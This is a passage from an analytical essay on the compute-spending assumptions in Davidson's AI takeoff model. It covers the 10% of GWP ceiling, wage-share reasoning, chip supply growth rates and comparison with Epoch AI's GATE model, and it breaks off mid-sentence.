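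Signs of such a change had appeared by 2025. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors. It treats this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from more pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning. A cost series that counted only pretraining could then level off while the total cost of each new model kept rising.

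Cotra's framework can include reinforcement learning fairly easily. It compares the operations needed to train a model with the operations someone can afford, so a modeler can add up every stage of a model's training and apply the 1% ceiling to the total. The weak point is the estimate of the operations needed, which Cotra made for the training methods of 2020. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pretraining.

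The cost of experiments is harder to account for. Epoch AI has estimated the full development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra by adding supporting experiments and staff pay to the compute for the final run. Cotra allows for the same costs with her ratio of two to ten between total development cost and the cost of the final run, but the ratio could change over time. If it rose from two to ten for a developer, the same budget would buy a final run one-fifth the size. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, that would cancel almost six years of growth. The extra experiments might make up for this by producing better algorithms, which Cotra's model counts separately.

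A ceiling on a single training run doesn't cover inference, the running of finished models. When a model gives better answers by computing for longer, some of the compute that determines its ability is used after training, often at a customer's expense. Extending the ceiling from the final run to the whole project would raise it to 2–10% of a year's US GDP, or 0.5–2.5% of GWP, but that would still be one organization's budget. Covering everyone's inference requires a limit on world spending and an assumption about how chip owners divide their hardware between training and inference, which is the approach Davidson took.

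## The ceiling on total world spending in Davidson's model

In Davidson's model, world spending on compute grows faster after wake-up, the point at which investors and governments grasp AI's economic potential, rising by about 22% a year until it reaches 10% of gross world product. That share was about $10 trillion when he wrote his report. Based on the IMF's October forecast, it would be $12.8 trillion in 2026, more than seventeen times the combined capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect this year.

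The model also limits the fraction of the world's compute that one training run can use, and the share of world output that can go to hardware research. Davidson calls his numbers for this part of the model wild guesses.

### From a 60% wage share to a 10% ceiling

The 10% comes from a comparison with wages, which now make up about 60% of world output. AI that could do everything a human brain does would play a similar role in production, so Davidson reasons that the world might spend a similar share of its output on renting the chips that AI runs on. He then lowers the 60% to 10% because running AI has costs besides chips, and because the world may pay less for AI's work than it now pays for people's. It could pay less if things AI can't replace, such as machinery, limit production.

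Davidson doesn't say how much of this sixfold cut comes from each of the two reasons, and the split greatly affects the implied total spending on AI. If chips are half the cost of running AI, spending 10% of output on chips means spending 20% on AI in total, a third of today's 60% wage share. If chips are a quarter of the cost, the total is 40% of output. Someone who expects total spending on AI to equal half of today's wage share, with chips making up three quarters of it, would set the ceiling at 22.5% of output.

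The starting figure matters less. Davidson elsewhere puts labor's share of world output at about half, and the same sixfold cut would reduce that to about 8%.

The cut also has to cover costs that the model doesn't track. Davidson told a reader that energy and semiconductor costs entered the model only through the trend in operations per dollar. He had not modeled data costs, which he considered a significant limitation.

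### The leftover 30%

The full text of Davidson's report is inconsistent about the ceiling. Just after saying that spending grows until it reaches 10% of GWP, he asks "Why 30%?" and then explains a reduction from 60% to 10%. A footnote on training runs refers to an earlier assumption that the world might spend 30% of GWP on compute. In the passage on hardware research, semiconductor revenue grows toward $30 trillion.

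Davidson most likely lowered the ceiling from 30% to 10% and left the old figure in a few places. The ceiling is 10% in the sentence that defines it and in a footnote explaining that simulated AI usually reaches full automation before spending gets that high. In the published summary, Davidson caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world output, which is what a 10% ceiling implies if one run can use a tenth of all compute.

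The ceiling behind any particular result is the one in that run's input sheet, and users can change it. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where visitors can enter their own parameters. Under the instructions for the code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users copy a spreadsheet of inputs and set the values there.

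The published results also come from more than one version of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The difference may be unrelated to the ceiling, but anyone who quotes a date from this model should also state the ceiling used.

A 30% ceiling would be $38 trillion in 2026 dollars, which is more than the world's total current investment, including houses and power stations. The 10% figure is easier to defend and is the better reading of what Davidson meant.

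### How much of the world's compute one run can use

A developer could reach Davidson's maximum of 10% of a year's world compute by using 30% of all chips for four months. He calls this somewhat aggressive, but expects strong economic incentives to combine chips in large training runs. He also expects AI systems to keep learning while in use, which would make training harder to separate from use.

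Davidson commissioned a quick estimate of the world's computing capacity from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to see how far below this limit developers were. Lohn estimated about 2 × 10^28 operations a year for separate graphics processors, and ten times that including the slower processors in phones and other devices. Davidson thinks either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A tenth of world capacity would be between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 operations. The largest publicly known run in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 2 × 10^24, which left room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase.

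Davidson expected most of that room to disappear by 2030. He guessed that spending on the largest run would rise 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while world computing capacity rose fivefold. The largest run's fraction of world compute would then rise 80-fold, leaving room for it to grow another 10 to 100 times.

The room left to scale up affects takeoff more than the 10% limit itself. If AI can already do 20% of cognitive tasks while the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, a developer can multiply its training compute by buying up existing production. Davidson imagines one buyer taking most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and training a model with a hundred times the compute of any before it. This would cover half of his best-guess gap between 20% and 100% automation without any growth in world spending.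 Developers can't make that jump if they have already concentrated their chips by the time AI reaches 20%.

A limit of 10% for one run looks high given how developers have divided their compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train and that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so one of the company's most expensive runs used about 6% of a year's compute budget. A developer that owned a third of the world's AI chips and divided them the same way would use about 2% of world compute on its largest run.

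A reviewer of Davidson's draft objected to how it treated the tradeoff between training and running AI. A developer can sometimes get the same ability from a less thoroughly trained model by letting it compute longer on each task. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the draft switched this option off even though the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer thought developers would certainly use it, and had built a theoretical model in which it could replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training compute. If so, developers might prefer to use far less than 10% of the world's compute on one training run. In the published summary, Davidson lists the use of enormous amounts of compute for running AI among the features that distinguish his model from Cotra's, so he appears to have accepted at least part of this criticism.

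### The ceiling on hardware research

Davidson expects spending on chip research to grow along with spending on chips, because research increases the number of operations each dollar buys. In his example, a developer about to spend $1 trillion on compute for one run could profitably spend $500 billion on research that doubled that number. The whole semiconductor industry spent only about $70 billion a year on research in the early 2020s.

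Davidson's full text caps hardware research at 3% of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion a year. He derives this from the accounts of semiconductor companies, which took in about $550 billion a year and spent $70 billion on research. He describes their revenue as six times their research spending, although these figures give a ratio of nearly eight. If revenue grew toward $30 trillion, a sixth of it would approach $5 trillion. He halves this because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on research in all fields, though the halved figure is still higher than that total.

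The $30 trillion comes from the old 30% ceiling. Redoing the calculation with $10 trillion gives $1.3–1.7 trillion before halving and $0.6–0.8 trillion after, or somewhat less than 1% of GWP. In a footnote to the summary, Davidson gives the model's cap on hardware research as 1% of GWP. The research cap and the limit on one run are both a third as high in the summary as in the full text, as one would expect if he had lowered the main ceiling from 30% to 10% and adjusted the other two limits to match.

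The difference between 1% and 3% could eventually matter more for hardware research than for chip purchases. Tripling spending on chips buys three times as much compute, but in Davidson's model each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings in operations per dollar, so tripling cumulative research would multiply operations per dollar by about 240. That would take decades, because past research counts toward the total and a ceiling restricts only what companies add each year. The model also assumes that returns fall as chips approach physical limits. If research spending grew from $70 billion at 17% a year, Davidson's estimate for the period after wake-up, it would reach the 1% ceiling ($850 billion, based on the $85 trillion GWP he used) in about 15 years and the 3% ceiling ($2.5 trillion) in about 21.

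The room for growth also depends on what counts as hardware research. Davidson starts from the semiconductor industry's budget, but long-run progress in chips may depend on research in electronics and materials. Research in computing and electronics costs about $400 billion a year. From that starting point, spending could rise only sixfold before reaching 3% of GWP, and about twofold before reaching 1%. Research specifically on AI chips, by contrast, costs perhaps a few billion dollars a year and could grow several hundredfold.

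### What the ceilings allow for a single run

A single training run can cost at most 10% of 10% of GWP, or 1%. With the older value of 30%, the limit is 3% of GWP, which is the figure in Davidson's footnote on training runs. The dollar amounts below are based on 2026 world output.

| Limit on one training run | Share of GWP | $ billion | Multiple of Cotra's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 1% of US GDP | 0.25% | 326 | 1 |
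| Davidson: 10% of GWP × 10% of compute | 1% | 1,280 | 4 |
| Davidson's older figure: 30% × 10% | 3% | 3,840 | 12 |
| 10% of GWP × 2% of compute | 0.2% | 256 | 0.8 |

Davidson concedes that 3% is a lot next to Cotra's 0.25%. He argues that the training run would happen in a world where AI already generates tens of trillions of dollars a year, so its backers would have far more money and much better evidence that the investment would pay off. Cotra based her budget for 2040 on a single company's finances, so it would be too small in that world.

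The table's last row uses the 2% estimated from OpenAI's spending. With that figure, Davidson's limit for one run is slightly below Cotra's, even though he allows the world to spend 10% of its output on compute. His higher limit therefore depends as much on developers concentrating their chips on one run as on how much the world is willing to spend.

### Would AI earn what workers earn?

The wage comparison assumes that payments for AI would stay roughly in line with payments to the workers it replaces. Whether they would depends on how scarce the chips are. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and AI can do the same job on chips that cost $10,000 a year to own and run. If chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price of the work toward $10,000. If this happened across the economy and buyers wanted no more work than before, payments would fall from 60% of today's output to 12%. If chips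 are scarce, employers bid against one another until the price is close to $50,000. Payments then stay near 60% of output, and most of the money goes to chip owners as profit.

Davidson expects chips to be scarce after wake-up, but his model leaves out the higher prices that would follow. If each chip cost $50,000 instead of $10,000, spending 10% of GWP on renting chips would pay for a fifth as many. The model therefore uses a chip price that makes most sense when chips are plentiful, even though its spending share makes most sense when they are scarce.

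When work becomes cheaper, buyers also want more of it. Whether total payments then rise or fall as a share of output depends on how easily more AI work can make up for a shortage of everything else. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (0.6*L*^*ρ* + 0.4*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is output, *L* is the amount of work done, and *K* stands for machines, buildings and other inputs that AI can't replace. All three equal 1 today. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, work receives a share of

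0.6*L*^*ρ* ÷ (0.6*L*^*ρ* + 0.4*K*^*ρ*)

Work and the other inputs are complements when *ρ* is below zero, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other, and substitutes when *ρ* is above zero. At zero, work's share of income never changes. Davidson's best guess for the tasks in his model is −0.5. If *ρ* is also −0.5 here, unlimited AI work with no additional machinery raises output by a factor of 0.4^(−2), or 6.25, close to the roughly sixfold limit he gives for that case.

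The table assumes that AI does all the work and that *K* stays at 1.

| Work done (today = 1) | Output if *ρ* = −0.5 (today = 100) | AI's share if *ρ* = −0.5 | AI's share if *ρ* = 0 | AI's share if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 288 | 32% | 60% | 83% |
| 100 | 473 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 5% | 60% | 98% |

Payments to AI don't have to track payments to workers. A hundredfold increase in work cuts the share of output paid for it from 60% to 13% if work and other inputs are complements. If they are substitutes, the share rises to 94%, because AI work takes over most of what machines and buildings used to contribute.

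Davidson's own value of *ρ* supports a large cut from 60%. If chips are half the cost of running AI, the share of output spent on chips is 16% when work increases tenfold and 6.5% when it increases a hundredfold, so his 10% lies between the two. Such increases are plausible in his model, where he finds that the compute needed to run AI rarely delays automation and that AI systems soon greatly outnumber people. A falling share also doesn't have to mean less money. With a hundredfold increase in work, 13% of output goes to AI, but the economy is almost five times as large, so the total is slightly more than workers receive today.

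The result depends on the assumption that *K* stays fixed. AI could help build factories and machines, and only the ratio of *L* to *K* affects the shares. If work increased a hundredfold and other inputs tenfold, AI's share would be 32%, the same as when work alone increases tenfold. Slow progress in robotics would lower AI's share. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that Davidson allows for this by giving capital a larger share of production. If capital's weight were 0.6 instead of 0.4, a tenfold increase in work would leave AI with 17% of output.

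### Objections from history and from new kinds of work

Economists call it a Baumol effect when sectors that become more productive shrink as a share of output. Davidson writes in the summary that Baumol effects will reduce the fraction of output paid to automated tasks. His production equations include this effect, but the spending ceiling stays fixed when AI's simulated earnings change.

Another reader worried that Davidson's reasoning would also have predicted too much from the industrial revolution, which by the reader's guess automated at least 70% of pre-industrial tasks, weighted by their value at the time. If those tasks had kept their share of output, the owners of machines would now receive at least 70% of it, but wages are still about 60%, which counts against a simple wage comparison. People moved to work that machines couldn't do, and that work became a larger part of the economy.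 The precedent is weaker for AI that can do every cognitive task, since people would have much less work to move to.

The reviewer quoted above raised the possibility that, before AI can do everything people do, it might do valuable cognitive work that no person could have done. This would increase AI's share. Today's wage bill includes nothing for such work, so a ceiling based on wages could be too low. The reviewer asked how hard it would be to add these tasks to the model's production functions. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these tasks would be worth.

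The wage comparison also fits the end of takeoff better than the beginning. At the start, a ceiling of 10% of GWP would let compute spending absorb all of the roughly $10 trillion a year that Davidson thinks AI could then add to world output. Investors might accept this if they expected much larger returns later, but they would be spending money that AI had not yet earned. If the ceiling is supposed to reflect AI's earnings, it is therefore too loose at that stage. This matters little while spending is still far below 10%, as it usually is in Davidson's simulations.

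### Buying chips or renting them

Davidson's argument is about the cost of renting chips, because wages pay for a year of work and the comparable expense is a year's use of chips. But the spending he projects to rise toward the ceiling follows the number of chips the world produces each year, so it is closer to spending on purchases, which can differ considerably from rent.

Suppose chips lose 30% of their value each year and their owners need a 10% return. A year's use then costs 40% of the value of the chips installed. If purchases grow at a continuous rate *g*, the installed stock settles at 1 ÷ (*g* + 0.3) times a year's purchases, so

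yearly rent = purchases × 0.4 ÷ (*g* + 0.3)

| Growth of purchases | Installed chips, in years of purchases | Rent when purchases are 10% of GWP | Purchases when rent is 10% of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 1.9 | 7.7% of GWP | 13% of GWP |
| 3% a year | 3.0 | 12.1% of GWP | 8.3% of GWP |

A limit on rent is therefore looser than a limit on purchases while purchases are growing quickly, and tighter once purchases grow only as fast as the economy. The choice between them also affects the limit for one training run. When purchases are at the 10% ceiling, renting a tenth of the world's chips for a year-long run costs 0.8% of GWP if purchases are growing quickly and 1.2% if they are growing only as fast as the economy.

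These differences are smaller than the threefold gap between 10% and 30%, so the distinction hardly changes what the model allows. It matters more for judging whether the ceiling is realistic. Customers can pay rent out of the income that AI's work brings them, as employers pay wages, but someone has to finance chip purchases in advance, out of savings that could have paid for housing, factories or power stations.

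## How fast the share is allowed to rise

Spending on AI compute is now roughly 0.6% of gross world product, so its share would have to rise almost seventeenfold to reach Davidson's ceiling of 10%. At the growth rate in his model, spending would reach the ceiling in about 15 years, around 2041. At the rate the four largest technology companies plan for 2026, it would get there in a little over five years, around 2031.

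### The wake-up switch

Investment in Davidson's model grows at one rate before wake-up and another after it. Wake-up happens when AI has automated 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson values that much automation at about $3 trillion a year, or 6% of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays in wages. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which he took as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

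He justifies the switch by arguing that investors and governments were underestimating AI. They were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in it, while he thought systems short of full automation could add tens of trillions to annual output. He expected them to notice this by the time AI was producing that much, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. The 6% threshold therefore approximates when they would change their minds, which might happen well before or after AI reaches it.

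The table gives Davidson's central guesses as continuous growth rates. The first rate is based on the assumption that spending on graphics processors rises fivefold between 2022 and 2030.

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | about 20% (graphics processors) | 22% |
| Largest run's fraction of world compute | rises until 2030, then stays level | 75%, until it reaches its maximum |
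| Spending on hardware research | 5% | 17% |
| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% |

Wake-up barely changes the growth of world spending if the earlier rate covers only graphics processors, but the change would be large if it covers all semiconductors, whose revenue grew by 6% a year from 2012 to 2020. In both cases, the immediate effect on training comes mostly from concentrating chips in the largest run. Spending on that run grows at 97% a year (22% from world spending plus 75% from the run's rising share) until the run reaches its maximum fraction of world compute, then at 22%. In a simple calculation that leaves out AI's own contribution to research, Davidson finds that effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later.

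After wake-up, compute spending grows at 22% and output at 3%, so the share of output spent on compute grows at 19%. The share keeps that pace even when AI speeds up the economy, because Davidson adds any extra output growth to spending growth. If output grows at 5% instead of 3%, spending grows at 24% instead of 22%. In a simplified version of the model, AI adds 0.5 × *f* × *g* to output growth, where *f* is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs and *g* is the growth rate of effective compute. With *g* at 100%, AI adds more than 22 percentage points once it performs about 45% of tasks. From then on, economic growth would contribute more to the growth of compute spending than the rising share does. Davidson considers this treatment conservative, since a world short of chips would probably direct much of its AI toward making them.

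The model's code works out the training compute needed for 5% and 10% automation from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%, which can shift the timing of the switch in an odd way. Suppose someone raises their estimate for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations but keeps their estimate for 20% automation at 10^32. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% automation from about 4 × 10^30 operations to 3 × 10^29, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. This is odd because learning that the hardest tasks need more compute is no reason to lower the estimate for the easiest ones. A user who changes the gap should therefore check whether the wake-up date has moved.

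Investors might also respond differently than Davidson assumes. He worries that the model is too conservative about hardware research, because spending on it could jump at wake-up as well as grow faster afterward. But he also accepts that AI companies might capture little of the value they create. They might then be unable to finance training runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after many investors had woken up.

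### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson expects chip production to be the limit after wake-up, so he asks how fast an industry can expand when customers will buy everything it makes. He looks at four growth rates and narrows each to the range he thinks it supports.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson drew from it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% | left out of the average |
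| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Wartime munitions production | 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The three midpoints average 21.7%, which he rounds to 22%. He would be surprised by a rate below 10%, which seems too low for a world doing its best to make more chips, or above 40%, which would mean doubling production in less than 21 months.

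Davidson gave semiconductor revenue the least weight because weak demand had often held it back. It grew at 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and at 18% from 2018 to 2020, and the higher rate could reflect either what the industry can do or a temporary surge. TSMC is a better guide because a single company can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals. Its revenue grew at 14% a year over the ten years to 2021 and at 29% over the last two years. Its capital spending grew at 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, so higher prices probably don't explain most of the rise in revenue. But its workforce grew at only 8%, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. TSMC can also recruit experienced engineers from competitors, which the industry as a whole can't do.

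Munitions are the only case in which governments wanted as much as possible of one product and paid for it. Munitions output in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly grew at 20–45% a year. In the United States growth reached 80%, but from a much smaller base relative to the economy. Davidson lowers the range for chips because their supply chain is more complicated, and because wartime governments could refit existing factories such as car plants, which can make tank parts but not advanced processors.

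The last row assumes that the number of chip factories, or fabs, doubles in the time it takes to build one. Estimates of the building time run from two to five years, which gives a growth rate of 14–35%. The idea is that the staff of each fab help to build a second one and train its workers. Davidson calls the assumption aggressive, but it could also be too cautious, because construction time doesn't set the growth rate by itself. An industry with enough money, equipment and engineers could start three fabs for every one it already had, and output would quadruple when they opened.

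He also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30%, but left it out. He thought AI chips were growing mainly by displacing other chips in existing fabs, which couldn't continue once they made up most of the industry's output.

The average isn't very sensitive to his choices. Adding the midpoint for semiconductor revenue lowers it to 19%. Using the original growth rates for the other three, without narrowing them, raises it to 26%. The larger uncertainty is whether any of these cases resembles a world where people have just realized how valuable AI is.

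### When more money buys few extra chips

Davidson counts dollars as chips, which requires him to assume that a leading chip's price stays constant in the long run, so that each improvement gives buyers more computing for the same money. He calls this a bold assumption and says this part of the framework feels conceptually confused to him.

The assumption that chip prices stay constant matters most when demand rises suddenly. Suppose the world buys a million AI chips at $30,000 each, for $30 billion. The next year, buyers double their budget to $60 billion, but fabs can make only 1.26 million chips. The price rises to about $47,600, and the doubled budget buys only 26% more chips. A model that assumes a constant price would count two million chips, almost 60% too many.

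How the money divides between chips and higher prices depends on the elasticity of supply, *ε*, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%:

growth in chips = growth in spending × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

| Elasticity of supply | Extra chips when spending doubles | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

The elasticity of chip supply is low over a few months, because fabs are already running at full capacity, and higher over several years, because new fabs can open. If spending doubled within one year, the extra money would therefore go largely to chipmakers' profits, but if it doubled over five years, the money would mostly buy more chips.

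Rising chip prices also make spending reach the ceiling sooner. If chip production grows at 22% a year and prices stay level, spending goes from 0.6% to 10% of GWP in about 15 years, and yearly chip production rises 26-fold. If prices also rise at 10% a year, spending reaches 10% in under ten years, but yearly production rises only about eightfold. So faster growth in the spending share can leave the world with fewer chips when it reaches the ceiling. A modeler who raises the share growth rate to match recent spending should check how much of that spending bought more hardware.

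In 2025, at least, much of the extra spending bought more compute. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed AI compute grew 2.7-fold that year, a continuous rate of 99%, while the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta grew at 49%. Higher prices would have made compute grow more slowly than capital expenditure. The 50-percentage-point difference presumably came from better chips, budgets shifting toward AI, and other buyers.

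### Turning growth rates into years

The time needed to reach a ceiling is ln(ceiling ÷ current share) ÷ share growth rate. For a current share of 0.6% and a ceiling of 10%, the logarithm is 2.81, so the share would reach the ceiling in 14.8 years at Davidson's growth rate of 19%. The four companies plan to spend about 78% more in 2026 than in 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of 58%. If spending kept growing at that rate and world output grew at 5% in current dollars, the share would grow at 53% and reach the ceiling in 5.3 years.

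The last column below starts from 0.17%, the rough estimate for AI chips alone. The first three rows use Davidson's low, central and high rates with 3% output growth.

| Growth of spending | Growth of share | Years from 0.6% to 10% | Years from 0.17% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 40 | 58 |
| 22% | 19% | 15 | 21 |
| 40% | 37% | 8 | 11 |
| 58% (capex plans for 2026) | 53% | 5 | 8 |

Across Davidson's range of growth rates, spending that starts at 0.6% of world output takes between 8 and 40 years to reach the ceiling. Any plausible change in the ceiling would alter that time by much less. At his central rate, raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% adds less than six years.

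The 22% and the 58% measure different things. The 22% is a guess about how fast the number of chips can grow, at constant prices, for as long as it takes to reach the ceiling. The 58% is one year's planned growth in dollars, so it includes any rise in the price of chips, memory, land and labor. It also covers only four buyers, who can buy more by outbidding everyone else, whereas total world purchases are limited by what factories make. Davidson's model doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips, which he considers a weakness, so his rate applies to a much larger market than the four buyers' rate does. The buyers' capex also includes buildings, power equipment and some warehouses.

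If spending on compute kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would reach about $13 trillion a year in 2031 and exceed world output by 2036. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when growth will slow and to what rate.

### Chips, memory, power and buildings

Davidson lists the immense complexity of the chip supply chain as one reason more money might not quickly speed up AI progress. Each stage has its own lead time, and the slowest one limits the pace of the rest.

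The first limit is fab capacity. AI chips have so far grown much faster than the chip industry as a whole by taking over capacity from other products. If they use a fraction *s* of capacity, they can do this for at most ln(1 ÷ *s*) divided by the difference between the two growth rates. Spending on AI chips has grown about 59% a year since 2022, on the rough estimate given earlier. If the whole industry grows 18% a year, the fastest rate in Davidson's data, AI chips would take over every production line in eight years starting from 4% of capacity, which was about their share of semiconductor sales in 2022. Starting from 20%, they would do so in four years, and starting from 39%, in a little over two. Their true share of capacity is probably below their share of sales, which would give them more time. But phones, cars and data centers also need other chips, so the practical limit comes sooner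 than the formula implies.

After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as fab capacity, and fabs need specialized machines. Davidson's model allows an average of one year between designing a better chip and selling it. His conservative value is two and a half years, for designs that need a new fab. In reply to a reader's question, he agreed that the delay could be longer if rapid expansion also required new factories to build the machines inside the fabs. In the Europe 2031 forecast, growth in world compute slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of lithography machines. That rate is 22% in continuous terms, the same as Davidson's figure, but it includes improvements in the chips, so the number of chips would grow more slowly.

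A memory shortage can delay AI servers even when their processors are finished. These servers need large amounts of fast memory, and memory makers can supply more only by adding production lines or by switching lines away from memory for phones and computers. Switching is quicker, but it raises memory prices for everyone. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and memory prices double, the server costs 20% more, so a company that increases its budget by 20% gets no additional servers.

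For now, power and construction mainly cause delays, like the late deliveries that led Microsoft to lower its 2026 forecast. The fastest large industrial sites go from groundbreaking to operation in about six months, but most factories take one to two years. A company can plan around these delays by ordering early, as Alphabet appears to have done with its purchase commitments. Long construction times therefore don't necessarily lower the growth rate, but they make it hard to raise at short notice.

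Electricity could become a tighter limit as the share rises. If AI chips used 0.5% of the world's electricity today and each chip's consumption stayed the same, running 26 times as many would take 13% of current supply. More efficient chips would help only if makers used the gains to lower each chip's power consumption instead of making it faster.

A disruption could also reverse growth for a time. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and a war or blockade there would cut output however much investors were willing to spend. None of the cases in Davidson's table includes an event like this.

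### How fast an automated economy could build its own capital

All four of Davidson's comparisons come from economies that depend on human workers. If AI and robots could do every job, expansion would be limited by how fast existing machines, buildings and power stations could be used to build more of them, rather than by the supply of trained people.

Recent calculations estimate how fast an automated economy could grow using an input-output model, which records how much each industry buys from every other. The model divides the US economy into 71 industries and assumes that they keep using today's techniques, with machines replacing the workers. It also assumes that a planner directs investment to maximize growth without reducing anyone's current consumption. After allowing for the cost of the robots, the modeled economy can eventually grow at a continuous rate of 53% a year, doubling about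 every 16 months. If all equipment runs day and night, the rate rises to 71%, and the economy doubles about every 12 months.

The US economy can't start at that pace, because it makes too little of the machinery and metal that rapid growth requires. Output of both can double within months because it starts from a low base. Energy output grows much more slowly, since power stations need a lot of capital and the energy sector is already large.

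| Equipment use | Years until energy output doubles | Further years until it doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Day and night, half-year construction delay, half of output invested | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at most. Most of them either provide things people still need or, like houses, contain little that a factory could use. Wartime governments had an easier task because they could convert plenty of existing factories.

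A simpler version of the calculation shows why the share of output invested matters less here than one might expect. Imagine a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *r*. The rest of the economy adds a fraction *i* of its output each year. If producing a dollar of output takes *c* dollars of capital, total output doubles after

ln(1 + *rc* ÷ *i*) ÷ *r* years

Investing 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital, doubles the economy in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. In the formula for the doubling time, the investment share appears only inside a logarithm, while *r* also divides the whole expression.

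These results don't justify replacing 22% with 53% in a takeoff model. They assume full automation of physical as well as cognitive work from the start, whereas takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive work, and robots may come later. Even with full automation, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, which is growth of only 16% a year. Data centers can grow faster than that while they use a small part of the supply, but the first few years would look more like Davidson's estimate than like explosive growth. The calculations also assume a planner who coordinates every industry perfectly, and grouping the economy into 71 industries can hide shortages of particular items such as lithography machines. They are more useful for the period after takeoff. If they are roughly right, letting the share grow at a fixed 19% a year would be too slow by then, though with output growing 53% a year, the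 money available for chips would rise quickly even at a constant share.

### Was 22% too low?

Spending on AI chips has grown faster than Davidson assumed. He started from sales of about $20 billion in 2022. Growth of 22% a year would have brought sales to $48 billion in 2026, and growth of 40%, the top of his range, to about $100 billion. The four companies alone are probably spending about $215 billion. To illustrate how supply limits spending, Davidson had pointed out that nobody could buy $100 billion of AI chips in a year, because Nvidia's data-center revenue was then only about $10 billion. Spending passed $100 billion within four years.

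Higher prices can't account for all of this, because compute has also outgrown his estimate. Adding 25% for improvements in operations per dollar to his 22% gives 47%, or 1.6-fold growth a year, but new AI compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. This growth may even have come before wake-up as he defines it. Nobody has a reliable measure of how many tasks AI could readily automate, so it's hard to say whether AI has reached the 6% threshold. If it hasn't, investors moved sooner than they do in the model, and the model's switch should come earlier.

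However, Davidson meant the 22% to describe production of all chips once AI could no longer grow by taking capacity from other products. It still can, so the record since 2022 is weak evidence of how fast production will grow after that. The case for a slowdown is fairly strong, because AI chips have much less capacity left to take over than they had in 2022, and the four companies now spend nearly all the cash their operations bring in. Their plans for 2027 suggest that the share will grow at roughly 27–42%, down from 50% this year. Most of the evidence on building new capacity, from TSMC to wartime munitions, points to long-run rates between 15% and 35%.

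A single growth rate fits this pattern badly, so it makes more sense to let the share grow quickly for a few years and then more slowly. Each year of growth at 50% instead of 19% means the share reaches the ceiling about 1.6 years sooner. Two such years would raise the share from 0.6% to 1.6% and cut the total time to reach 10% from 15 years to about eleven and a half. The growth rate after those two years matters more. If chip production then grew at 40%, the top of Davidson's range, spending would reach the ceiling seven years from now, compared with 28 years if it grew at 10%.

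## Models that do without a fixed ceiling

Davidson sets the growth rate and ceiling of compute spending himself, and admits that his model doesn't treat AI investment as a choice made for profit. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, instead calculates spending from costs and returns. At its default settings, AI investment in the model is about a quarter of world output in 2025, whereas the capital expenditure of the four largest technology companies that year was 0.35% of gross world product.

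### How the planner divides output

For each year, the imaginary planner in *GATE* chooses how to divide output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories and houses, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also chooses how to divide compute between training AI and running it. The five uses of output can't add up to more than the total, so the only ceiling on AI's share is 100%.

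The planner wants to make the lifetime utility of a typical household as large as possible. The utility of consuming *c* in a given year is

(*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *η*)

with *η* set to 1.45, and the planner discounts future utility by 5% a year. The value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much as before, and if consumption rises tenfold, under 4%. A household that expects to be much richer later therefore has less reason to save now. In growth models of this kind, an investment is worthwhile if its annual return exceeds

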